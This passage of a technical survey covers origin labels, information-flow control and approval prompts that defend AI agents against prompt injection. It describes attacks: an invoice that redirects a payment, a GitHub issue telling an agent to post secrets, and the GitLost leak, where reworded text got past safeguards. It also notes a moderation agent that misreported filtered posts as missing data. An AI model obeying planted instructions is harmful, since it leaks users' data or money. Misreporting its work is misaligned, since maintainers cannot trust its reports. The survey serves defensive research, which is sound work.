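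*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces those judgements with a small trained network. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice supplies the amount but also contains an instruction to pay account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. PROVISO labels passages of text by their role, such as trusted or external, instead of applying this as a fixed rule to each argument. It learns from past outcomes whether to choose the agent's proposed action or an alternative, which can be a refusal or another way of doing the task.

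On AgentDojo with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, PROVISO completed 87.6% of tasks without attacks and 85.4% under attack, and 0.28% of attacks succeeded. These results are weaker evidence for origin labels than they seem. The external text reached the network inside the records of two complete attempts at the task, so it had no label of its own. PROVISO made both attempts in a copy of the environment before choosing one, which isn't possible with a real bank. Yan and colleagues also trained it separately for each benchmark and didn't test attacks designed against it.

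### Web pages that the agent has to look at

All these systems need separate pieces of data to label. An agent that operates a website through a browser often works from a screenshot that combines the site's buttons, a visitor's review and an advertisement in one image. Labeling the whole image untrusted would restrict the agent from its first step, because it has to look at the page to find the buttons before it can plan.

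*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* proposes masking the untrusted parts of a page before the agent sees it. The method uses the document object model, the browser's internal outline of the page, which contains enough information to tell trusted regions from untrusted ones without reading their text. The agent can work with the masked contents only through a restricted interface. On a hotel site, it might see the booking form and an empty box where the reviews would be, much as a model in FIDES sees the name of a hidden variable.

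Masking depends on deciding which regions of a page to trust. It suits pages where outsiders have added material to an honest site. But the Harbour Hotel itself wrote the advice to cancel other reservations, so the agent would still read it if the masking software treated the site owner's text as trusted.

*Prismata* (2026) instead adjusts what a web agent can see to suit its task. For example, it could hide reviews from an agent booking a room but show them to one comparing hotels. But software has to study the page to work out what the task requires, and an attacker may have written part of that page.

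## Measurements of what over-labelling costs

With their policies on, CaMeL and FIDES completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Some of those failures were intended, because untrusted text could have influenced the agent's action. Others may have come from label creep, the spread of untrusted labels to data that no untrusted text affected. Task completion rates don't separate the two, so researchers have begun to measure label creep directly. They have also counted how often a user has to step in when a check blocks an action.

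### A simulation without a language model

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in teams of agents, without using a language model. Each task is a random graph of tool calls, with arrows showing which calls need the result of an earlier one. The simulator divides the calls among several agents connected in a network. Certain calls introduce a high-sensitivity label, and an agent that receives this label keeps it. If two agents have no direct link, other agents pass the result along and pick up any label it carries. Untrusted labels would spread by the same rule.

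The study measures the damage as

utility loss = tool calls with a high label / all tool calls

A call has a high label if it introduces one or if its agent already has one. Suppose three agents make five calls in this order:

1. The web agent fetches a hotel's page, which introduces the label.
2. The mail agent looks up the hotel's address in the user's contacts.
3. The mail agent drafts an enquiry based on the page.
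4. The calendar agent reads the user's calendar.
5. The calendar agent adds a reminder.

If the web agent can send the page straight to the mail agent, only calls 1 and 3 have a high label, and the loss is two of the five calls, or 40%. If the page has to go through the calendar agent, calls 4 and 5 get the label too, and the loss is 80%. A single agent making all five calls would lose 100%.

The main experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. In teams of five agents, denser networks (those with more of the possible direct links) had lower losses. The rank correlation between density and loss reached -0.96, where -1 would mean that every denser network had a lower loss. This figure comes from only nine networks and doesn't measure the size of the differences, which were fairly small. When four of the 20 calls introduced a label, a star-shaped network with a central coordinator lost about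 5 percentage points more than an ideal network for the same tasks, and a ring lost about 3 points more.

Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the loss, but it created more links to monitor. A network that links every pair of agents has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20. Giving the tools that introduce labels to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss without adding agents. Even the ideal network lost some utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need a safe way to lower labels.

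The measure overstates the practical loss, because it counts every call with a high label, whether or not a policy would block it. If 10 of 20 calls introduce a label, the measured loss can't fall below 50%, even though a harness would normally let an agent fetch a web page. Random tasks may also differ from real ones, and the researchers left tests on real agents to future work. A simulation without a model also has to assume that every output depends on everything its agent has received, so it can't show how often that is true.

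### How many inherited labels are earned

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in ordinary programs that call a language model. These programs fill gaps in a prompt template with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. The researchers collected 2,842 of these calls from public code and ran them on four open models. Three commercial language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each output reflected each input.

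Depending on the model, 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output, so conservative merging would have been right about 86% to 88% of the labels it passed on. However, a language model had to reconstruct the inputs by inferring plausible values from the surrounding code. An agent's context window may also contain more unused text than these prompts do, because old tool results stay in the conversation after the agent has finished with them, whereas a programmer puts a value in a template for a reason.

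Sightline is a tool for finding the unused inputs, and it relies on a proof about attention. In a transformer, only attention carries information from one token to another. Suppose an attention head gives an earlier token s a weight a, between 0 and 1, when it updates a later position t. A small change to s can affect the result by changing the information that the head passes on or by changing the weight. Both effects are proportional to a, so

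change at t ≤ a × c × change at s

where c depends on the model and the rest of the text. If a is zero, a small change to s has no effect through that head. Xu and colleagues extend the argument through all the layers, including routes that pass through other tokens, and verified the proof by computer. It holds only to first order, meaning for very small changes to the input.

Larger changes can behave differently, because a token's content helps determine how much attention it receives. In an example constructed in the paper, an input gets a weight of about two in a billion, but changing that input raises its weight almost to 1 and reverses the model's answer. The original input determined the answer even though the model barely attended to it, much as the absence of "final notice" from a supplier's page determines that no reminder goes out. A head may also attend strongly to a token without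 changing the output, so attention weights can't prove whether an input was used.

Sightline instead learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It runs the model once over the finished prompt and output, records the attention from every head, and gives each input a score. Inputs that score below a threshold lose their labels.

To set the threshold, the researchers draw one input that reached the output from each of n code projects. For an acceptable miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score among these inputs, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 projects and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new project resembles the earlier ones, the chance that an input from it that reached the output scores below the threshold is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

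The table shows how many unearned labels Sightline removed at this setting, compared with the best of seven existing methods.

| Model | Sightline | Best existing method | Sightline, calibrated on a different code collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6% | 29.4% | 56.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% | 43.8% |

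One of the seven, *GIF* (2026), measures how much small changes to an input would shift the model's probabilities. That signal nearly disappears when the model is almost certain of its answer, even if the input is the reason for the certainty. Another method, a removal test, fails when a prompt contains the same content twice. Using attention avoids both problems.

Only 12% to 14% of inherited labels were unearned, so Sightline removed roughly 5% to 9% of the total. That may still help a great deal if the label from one unused web page is the only reason a harness blocks an action. If the output also used another untrusted page, the harness still blocks the action after the first page's label is removed.

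On AgentDojo, the researchers ran a Qwen3 8B agent under attack and compared the methods on 120 of its tool-call turns, this time allowing a miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode (one complete run of a task). Under a policy like that of FIDES, none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through. The researchers counted labels and attacks, so the test doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete.

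With only 34 calls, a true failure rate of about 8% could still produce no failures. The attackers also weren't trying to fool Sightline. Its statistical guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble past ones, so it doesn't limit misses on text written to cause them.

### Regenerating the answer without untrusted text

An earlier method avoids this risk by removing the untrusted input itself as well as its label. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first let the model answer a request x using the full set of documents C. They then calculate how likely the same answer y would be with only the trusted documents C_T. If U measures how well the model predicts the answer, the test is

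U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C_T) ≤ λ

where λ is the largest acceptable drop. When the answer passes, the model writes a new one from the trusted documents alone, and the system returns that version with a trusted label.

In one example, a user asks for the population of New York City. A trusted source gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. The system can drop the untrusted source because the model can answer from the trusted one. If the test wrongly marks an untrusted document as unnecessary, the new answer may be worse, but its label is still correct because the model wrote it without that document. A similar mistake by Sightline would put a trusted label on an output that untrusted input had influenced.

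The researchers tested the method on 40 short agent conversations. A better label was possible in 20 of them, and the method found it in 17 of those 20 with the smaller of two Llama 2 models and in 19 with the larger. It did less well on questions about pairs of news articles. A better label was possible for only 647 of 3,465 questions, and the method found it for about 57% of those with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

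These models date from 2023, and the method needs extra model runs for each answer. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the label from improving, which blocks useful work without hijacking the agent. The method can't help when the task needs the untrusted text. A summary of the Harbour Hotel's page has to use that page, so the summary stays untrusted. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use this kind of labelling, but they chose the conservative rule for simplicity.

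### Counting the user's approvals

When a check fails, the harness can ask the user to approve the call instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that many evaluations ignored this option and so made labels look worse than they are. They stopped the labelled agent at every violation but let the undefended agent do anything. In practice, a product without labels would often ask the user before each consequential action, including the harmless ones.

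They therefore count the approvals each agent needs. For every task that an agent completes, they add up the calls that fail the policy check and assume that a person would approve each of them. They also calculate

completion at k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks

A value of k = 0 means that the agent worked entirely alone.

Their own agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES that plans around the labels. The model can see each tool's policy and the current label of its conversation. Before it opens a hidden variable, it must explain why it needs the text and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then either ask the user to endorse the text or accept an untrusted conversation. If it only has to report an appointment to the user, for example, it doesn't need an endorsement, because no restricted call will follow.

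The table gives the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs without attacks.

| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Labels with conservative merging | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
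| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Adding labels to the basic agent removed about a fifth of the approvals without changing how many tasks it completed. Planning made a much bigger difference, and Prudentia needed fewer than one approval for every ten tasks it completed. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depended on the model. With o3-mini, an older reasoning model, Prudentia needed 16.4 approvals, compared with 18.8 for FIDES. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without approval but more in total.

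Prudentia also uses more text. On the banking tasks with GPT-4o, the estimated cost per task was 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs.

On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The user's tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to read what strangers wrote. Tasks are harder when untrusted text has to influence the next action, because planning can then reduce the number of approval requests but not eliminate them.

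No real users took part in these experiments. The security result assumes that a person would stop any harmful call that reached them, which is a strong assumption about someone who sees many such requests.

### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so the 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

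In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

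Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing file problems. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

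Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. They were more willing to approve some than others, with 88% allowing a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% allowing a public post about the trip.

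Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach that the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they approved 66.8% of the overreach actions it asked about. Yan's agent overreached without an attacker, and no real money or data was at stake, so the exact rates may not apply to prompt injection. Still, the experiment is evidence against the assumption that people will review each prompt carefully once there are fewer of them.

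Origin labels could also improve the prompts themselves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless unless the prompt shows where the file's contents came from.

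They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
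| The same facts, with the data's history linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information reduced unsafe approvals but roughly doubled the time people needed. It is less clear whether linking the data's history to the action helped more than providing the full log. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked version than with the full log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

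The slower prompts are practical only if there are few of them. At 33 seconds each, the 52 approvals that the basic GPT-5 agent needed would take about 29 minutes, while Prudentia's 7.3 would take about four. Even then, people would approve some unsafe actions. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either the full log or the linked version.

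## Origin labels in released agent products and web standards

Microsoft and GitHub both released origin labels for agents in the first half of 2026. Microsoft's software lets an agent read untrusted text and then restricts the agent's tools, while GitHub's removes the text before the agent sees it. The Model Context Protocol and WebMCP, two schemes for connecting agents to outside tools, require less of the harness. They let a tool's supplier describe it with hints, and each agent's developer decides what to do with those hints.

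### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft added a version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains the feature with an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each GitHub project keeps its files in a repository, and anyone can post a bug report, called an issue, in a public one.

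The developer gives the agent four tools and writes the labels and rules for each:

| Tool | Label on what it returns | Rule for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | Untrusted, and public if the repository is public | None |
| Read a file | Trusted and private | None |
| Post a comment | – | The run must contain nothing private |
| Write a file | – | The run must contain nothing untrusted |

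As in the research version of FIDES, the framework conservatively merges these labels over the whole run and checks the merged label against a tool's rule before each call to that tool.

In Microsoft's example, an outsider posts what looks like a normal report of a failed build. Further down, the text tells the agent to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a reply. The agent is fooled and tries to do it:

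| What the agent does | Label of the run afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Reads the secrets file | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Tries to post the secrets | Untrusted, private | Blocked |

If the planted text had told the agent to overwrite a file, the framework would have blocked that call too, because the run was already untrusted. The developer can have the framework ask the user for approval instead of blocking the call.

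The comment tool has no rule about untrusted text, so an injection could still get the agent to post something false or insulting, as long as the run contained nothing private. A developer could add such a rule, but then the agent would need approval for every reply to an issue it had read.

By default, the framework also hides untrusted results from the main model, as the research version does. Microsoft turned this off in the example to show that the rules work even when the main model reads the attack. Hiding the text gives more protection, but it requires running an isolated model, and the agent has to work from summaries.

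Microsoft lists several limits. The most serious is that the framework treats whatever an unlabelled tool returns as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a tool, its output passes every check, like a file downloaded with curl, and the agent works normally, so the developer gets no sign of the mistake. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

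Label creep is another limit. Once an untrusted issue enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue. Microsoft is considering labels for individual messages, or labels that decay in some way when the harness compacts the conversation. Decay would need great care, because Dabirsiaghi and Fei's team both found planted text passing for the user's words after compaction, when the harness would still need the label.

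The approval prompts are also basic. They name the tool and the label that caused the block but don't fully explain why. Hossain's volunteers approved the fewest unsafe actions when the prompt linked the data's history to the action, so a fuller prompt might be worth the extra reading time.

Microsoft suggests using ordinary tool calling instead of the feature when an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is a wrong answer. An agent that only looks up bin prices would fall into that group.

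### GitHub's integrity levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents automatically in response to events in a repository, such as a new issue. A project maintainer writes the agent's instructions in plain English. The product became generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

Its integrity filter gives every issue, comment and code change a level based on GitHub's own records. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by the company's research group, sets out five levels. From most to least trusted, they are:

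| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main code, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from people with no history on the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts that a maintainer has blocked |

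The maintainer sets a minimum integrity level, called min-integrity. When the agent requests data, a gateway between the agent and GitHub works out the level of each item and passes on only those that meet the minimum. According to GitHub's reference page, the minimum is "approved" for public repositories by default, while private repositories have no filter. The setting replaced a simpler on-off "lockdown" option in March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026).

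This is close to Biba's strict integrity policy, which forbids reading less trusted data. The level is also hard to forge because the gateway looks up who posted an issue and ignores claims in the text, such as a stranger's "approved by the maintainers."

Maintainers can endorse individual items by adding a GitHub label that raises an issue to "approved", listing an outside contractor as trusted, or turning on a feature that treats a maintainer's thumbs-up as an endorsement. They can also lower an item's level, which overrides any endorsement. Nothing can raise content from a blocked account.

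Accepting a code change is the strongest endorsement, because it moves a stranger's work straight to the top level. But a reviewer who checks that the code works may not consider how an agent would interpret the comments in it. GitHub Next also warns that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, everything they post from it will count as approved.

The level describes who posted an item, which is sometimes different from who wrote the words. If a maintainer pastes a stranger's message into a comment, the comment counts as approved. An agent could cause the same problem by summarising a stranger's issue and posting the summary from an account on the maintainer's trusted list. A second agent with a higher floor would then read the summary. GitHub's calculation doesn't include the summary's sources, so it doesn't prevent this form of provenance laundering.

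Underneath the five levels is a more general system called decentralised information flow control, or DIFC. It gives the agent and each resource two sets of tags. S is the set of secrecy tags, which record the private sources of data, and I is the set of integrity tags, which record how far to trust it. With a for the agent and r for the resource, the rules are:

- The agent may read r only if S_r ⊆ S_a and I_r ⊇ I_a.
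- The agent may write to r only if S_r ⊇ S_a and I_r ⊆ I_a.

An agent may read only data that it has clearance for and that is trustworthy enough, and it may not write secrets to a place that lacks the matching tags. One piece of software, which GitHub calls a guard, interprets GitHub's records and assigns the tags. Another compares the sets of tags without interpreting them, so developers would only have to write a new guard to add a source such as Slack.

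GitHub has so far put only part of this into force. The product tracks secrecy tags but doesn't yet block anything because of them.

### What the filter removed

GitHub uses the filter on the repository where it develops Agentic Workflows, and an automated workflow there reports how often the filter removes something. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counts 1,543 removals in 52 runs during the week to 19 March. An agent that sorts new issues (616 removals) and one that moderates discussions (615) accounted for 80% of them.

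Both agents are meant to process what outsiders post, and the filter, working as designed, withheld much of it. The report describes this as expected but recommends considering a looser setting for both agents.

The totals are a poor measure of attacks. The filter counts a removal each time it withholds an item, and these agents requested the list of issues 20 to 25 times in a single run, so the same few posts could be counted many times. The report doesn't estimate how many of the posts were hostile. It attributes a peak of 1,473 removals on 19 March to a busy day for issues. GitHub also released the min-integrity setting that day, which may partly explain the peak.

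Later weekly counts varied widely. GitHub reported 439 removals on 1 April and 1,189 about a week later. It attributed most of a one-day spike of 940 in the second figure to a workflow that reports on the organisation's health, and again raised the option of relaxing the filter for that workflow's agent. By mid-May, the weekly count in GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) was only 23. These figures come from one unusual repository, whose staff built the filter, so they can't show how often other projects would lose something useful.

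When the filter hid a post, the moderation agent reported that data was missing instead of recording that it had skipped the post, according to GitHub's *Repository Chronicle* (2026). A maintainer couldn't easily tell a filtered post from a technical fault. For spam detection, GitHub's reference page suggests setting the floor to "none", which lets the agent see everything, and having someone review the agent's output before it takes effect.

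A high floor works better for an agent that edits code, because it can do most of its work from material the project has already accepted. Agents that answer the public need another kind of protection, such as limits on what they may do after reading untrusted input.

### GitLost

GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a design that limits what an agent can do, on the assumption that it may act against its user. The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall and has no access to passwords. It can't change the repository directly, so it submits proposed changes. After it exits, other software checks their type and number, removes secrets and applies the changes that pass.

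In July 2026, Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an attack that got past GitHub's safeguards. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a workflow in which an AI agent read an issue when someone assigned it and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including a private one. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that resembled a routine request from a colleague and included, among other questions, one about the private repository. The agent answered all the questions and so published the contents of a private file. The safeguards were meant to prevent this, but the researchers found that a small change in wording defeated them.

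In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, published by DevOps.com, Levi blames the combination of permissions and inputs in an agent that could read private code, took in text from the public and had a way to publish. These are the three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Some developers didn't accept that this was a flaw in GitHub. MCP Directory's *GitLost* explains that the workflow's settings gave the agent access only to its own repository, but the researchers had separately supplied a token with wider access, which GitHub's documentation advises against. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that real organisations probably use broad tokens too because they are convenient, though it gives no figures.

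The workflow's configuration included the integrity filter but set its minimum level from a variable, so the configuration doesn't show which level applied. A high minimum might have hidden an outsider's issue. But the configuration only limited the agent to one comment. It accepted any content in that comment and didn't check it for private text.

GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories while the secrecy tags have no effect. The write rule would have stopped this leak. Reading the private repository would have added its tag to S_a, and a public comment lacks that tag, so S_r ⊇ S_a would have been false. Microsoft's example agent has an equivalent rule, which is why it could read the secrets file but couldn't post what it found.

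GitHub had not released a code fix when The Next Web's *GitLost* covered the attack in July. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reports that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure. The October release added enclaves, isolated environments meant to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. Much still depends on the maintainer, because the standard protections don't cover custom jobs that a maintainer adds or workflows that give the agent direct write permission, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

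### Hints from tool suppliers

GitHub can label its own content because it knows who posted it. An agent that uses tools from many companies needs a common way to receive such labels. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's harness acts as the client. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four true-or-false hints to each tool:

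| Hint | What it indicates | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True |

The last of these is closest to an origin tag. MCP's maintainers advise clients to treat anything that counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

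The defaults are the reverse of Microsoft's. If a server supplies no hints, the client should assume that the tool can do damage and may return text written by a stranger. Many servers supply none, and the maintainers acknowledge that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A client that applied them fully would have to treat every tool without hints as dangerous, including many harmless ones.

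A dishonest server can also give false hints, for instance by describing a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The standard ended up calling them hints and telling clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. Most clients distinguish between servers only by whether the user has installed them.

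Even an accurate hint is coarse, because it has one value for everything the tool returns. A search of the user's inbox has the same hint whether it finds a note from a manager or an advertisement. SEP-1913, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI, would add annotations for trust and sensitivity, based on gaps the two companies found while running MCP in their own products. It was a draft in March 2026, when four related proposals were also open. A working group that includes Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic planned to consider whether servers should label each response as well as each tool. With labels on responses, an email server could mark the advertisement without marking the manager's note.

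The client would still have to apply a response's label to whatever the model wrote next, because the server can't follow the data that far. The maintainers give the example of a client that treats the whole session as tainted after a tool returns untrusted data, and asks for approval more often from then on. They don't regard hints as enforcement, and recommend network controls or a sandbox to anyone who needs a guarantee that data can't leave.

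They also point out that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. In one demonstration, researchers planted instructions in a calendar event and combined an MCP calendar server with a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Reading a calendar is normally harmless, and a hint on the calendar tool alone couldn't have shown that the agent could also run code.

### Labels from websites

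WebMCP, which Google is trying out with sites that sign up, applies a similar idea inside the browser. A website offers tools to a visitor's agent, such as one that searches its hotel reviews. On its Chrome for Developers site, Google asks websites to set untrustedContentHint on any tool that returns visitors' posts or outside data. The hint marks the data as needing extra scrutiny but doesn't specify what the agent must do, and Google's guidance includes no rule for passing the label on to a summary. The browser itself enforces a different setting, exposedTo, which lists the other websites that may use a tool but has no effect on what an agent does with the reviews.

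Participants in a session at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had already debated in November 2025 whether to rely on labels from websites. According to the draft minutes, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), a participant listed as Victor proposed tracking where an agent's information came from, so that a site could refuse to let the agent use text from Reddit there. This would carry an origin tag from one website to another. He also suggested that browsers could keep some content away from agents altogether.

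AramZS, speaking as a developer for a publisher, objected that publishers would have reasons to mislabel their pages. A publisher that didn't want AI companies to use its articles could mark them all as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Agents that relied on the labels would then skip the articles and read the advertisements. Another participant noted that even advertising is hard to classify, because a user planning a trip might want the agent to consider a discounted flight but ignore a fake virus warning.

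mnot responded to a related worry, that labels on sensitive content would guide attackers to it, by arguing that the labels help defenders more. Attackers would find some of that content anyway and need only one weak point, mnot reasoned, whereas defenders have to protect everything. When dveditz objected that a browser can't tell honest hints from malicious ones, mnot answered that hints are no problem if "they're steering agents away".

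This is a reasonable answer to prompt injection, because a site that tells agents to distrust its text gives up influence over them. But dveditz described two ways the labels could still harm the user. A site could steer an agent away from the information the user asked for, which he compared to copy protection. Or a shop could mark its real price as unsafe and offer agents a higher price marked as safe. Another participant pointed out that an agent for a blind user might need to ignore some labels to do its job.

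The shop's trick needs both a favourable and an unfavourable label. A harness could defeat part of it by letting websites mark their own text as less trusted but never as more trusted, so labelling advertisements "trusted" would have no effect. The agent might still choose an unmarked price over a marked one, so a cautious design would have the harness report both prices to the user.

Under a rule like this, a website's hints are useful only if the harness trusts some sites, because a label that lowers trust changes nothing when the harness already distrusts everything on the web. On a trusted site, the label can separate the site's own words from its visitors'. Eric Lawrence, who writes text/plain and works on SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous websites, explains why that separation matters even on well-known sites. SmartScreen already keeps agents away from bad sites,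 but he doubts that it would recognise a site attempting a prompt injection. He also considers allowing agents to visit only good sites, but SmartScreen's closest equivalent to a list of those covers busy sites that are unlikely to host phishing or malware, and these still carry comments and adverts from strangers.

### Marking the untrusted or marking the trusted

The four schemes differ most in what happens when nobody supplies a label.

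| Scheme | Who sets the label | What an unlabelled item counts as | Whether the label spreads | What the check does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework | The developer of each tool | Trusted and public | To the rest of the run | Blocks a tool call or asks the user |
| GitHub's filter | GitHub's gateway, from its records | "None", if the author has no standing in the project | Not to text that someone reposts | Removes the item before the agent reads it |
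| MCP hints | The tool's server | Possibly from outside | Only if the client arranges it | Up to the client |
| WebMCP hint | The website | Up to the agent | No rule | Up to the agent or browser |

A scheme that marks untrusted data is easier to introduce because existing tools keep working until a developer labels them. But attackers have the most reason to leave the mark off, and an honest developer who forgets it won't find out until an attack succeeds. The file tags on macOS and Windows have the same weakness.

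If a system instead labels only trusted data, a missing label blocks something legitimate, and somebody notices. The label also needs better protection because attackers now have a reason to forge it, so it should come from a record that outsiders can't edit, such as GitHub's list of project members. Most web pages have no comparable record.

The drawback is that most of what an agent reads will have no trusted mark. This may hardly matter for a coding agent that works on accepted code. GitHub's issue-sorting agent is closer to the usual case, in which the user wants the agent to read what strangers have written. When a strict default blocks that work, the easiest remedy is to relax the default for the whole agent. Within weeks, GitHub's own reports included a proposal to do this. Endorsing single items is safer, but someone has to read each one first.

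Agent Framework could adopt the stricter default without hiding anything from the agent. An unlabelled tool result would make the run untrusted. The agent could still read and summarise the result, and only the tools restricted to trusted runs would stop working. Developers would have to label their reliable sources to use those tools again, and they would notice a missing label the first time a task failed.
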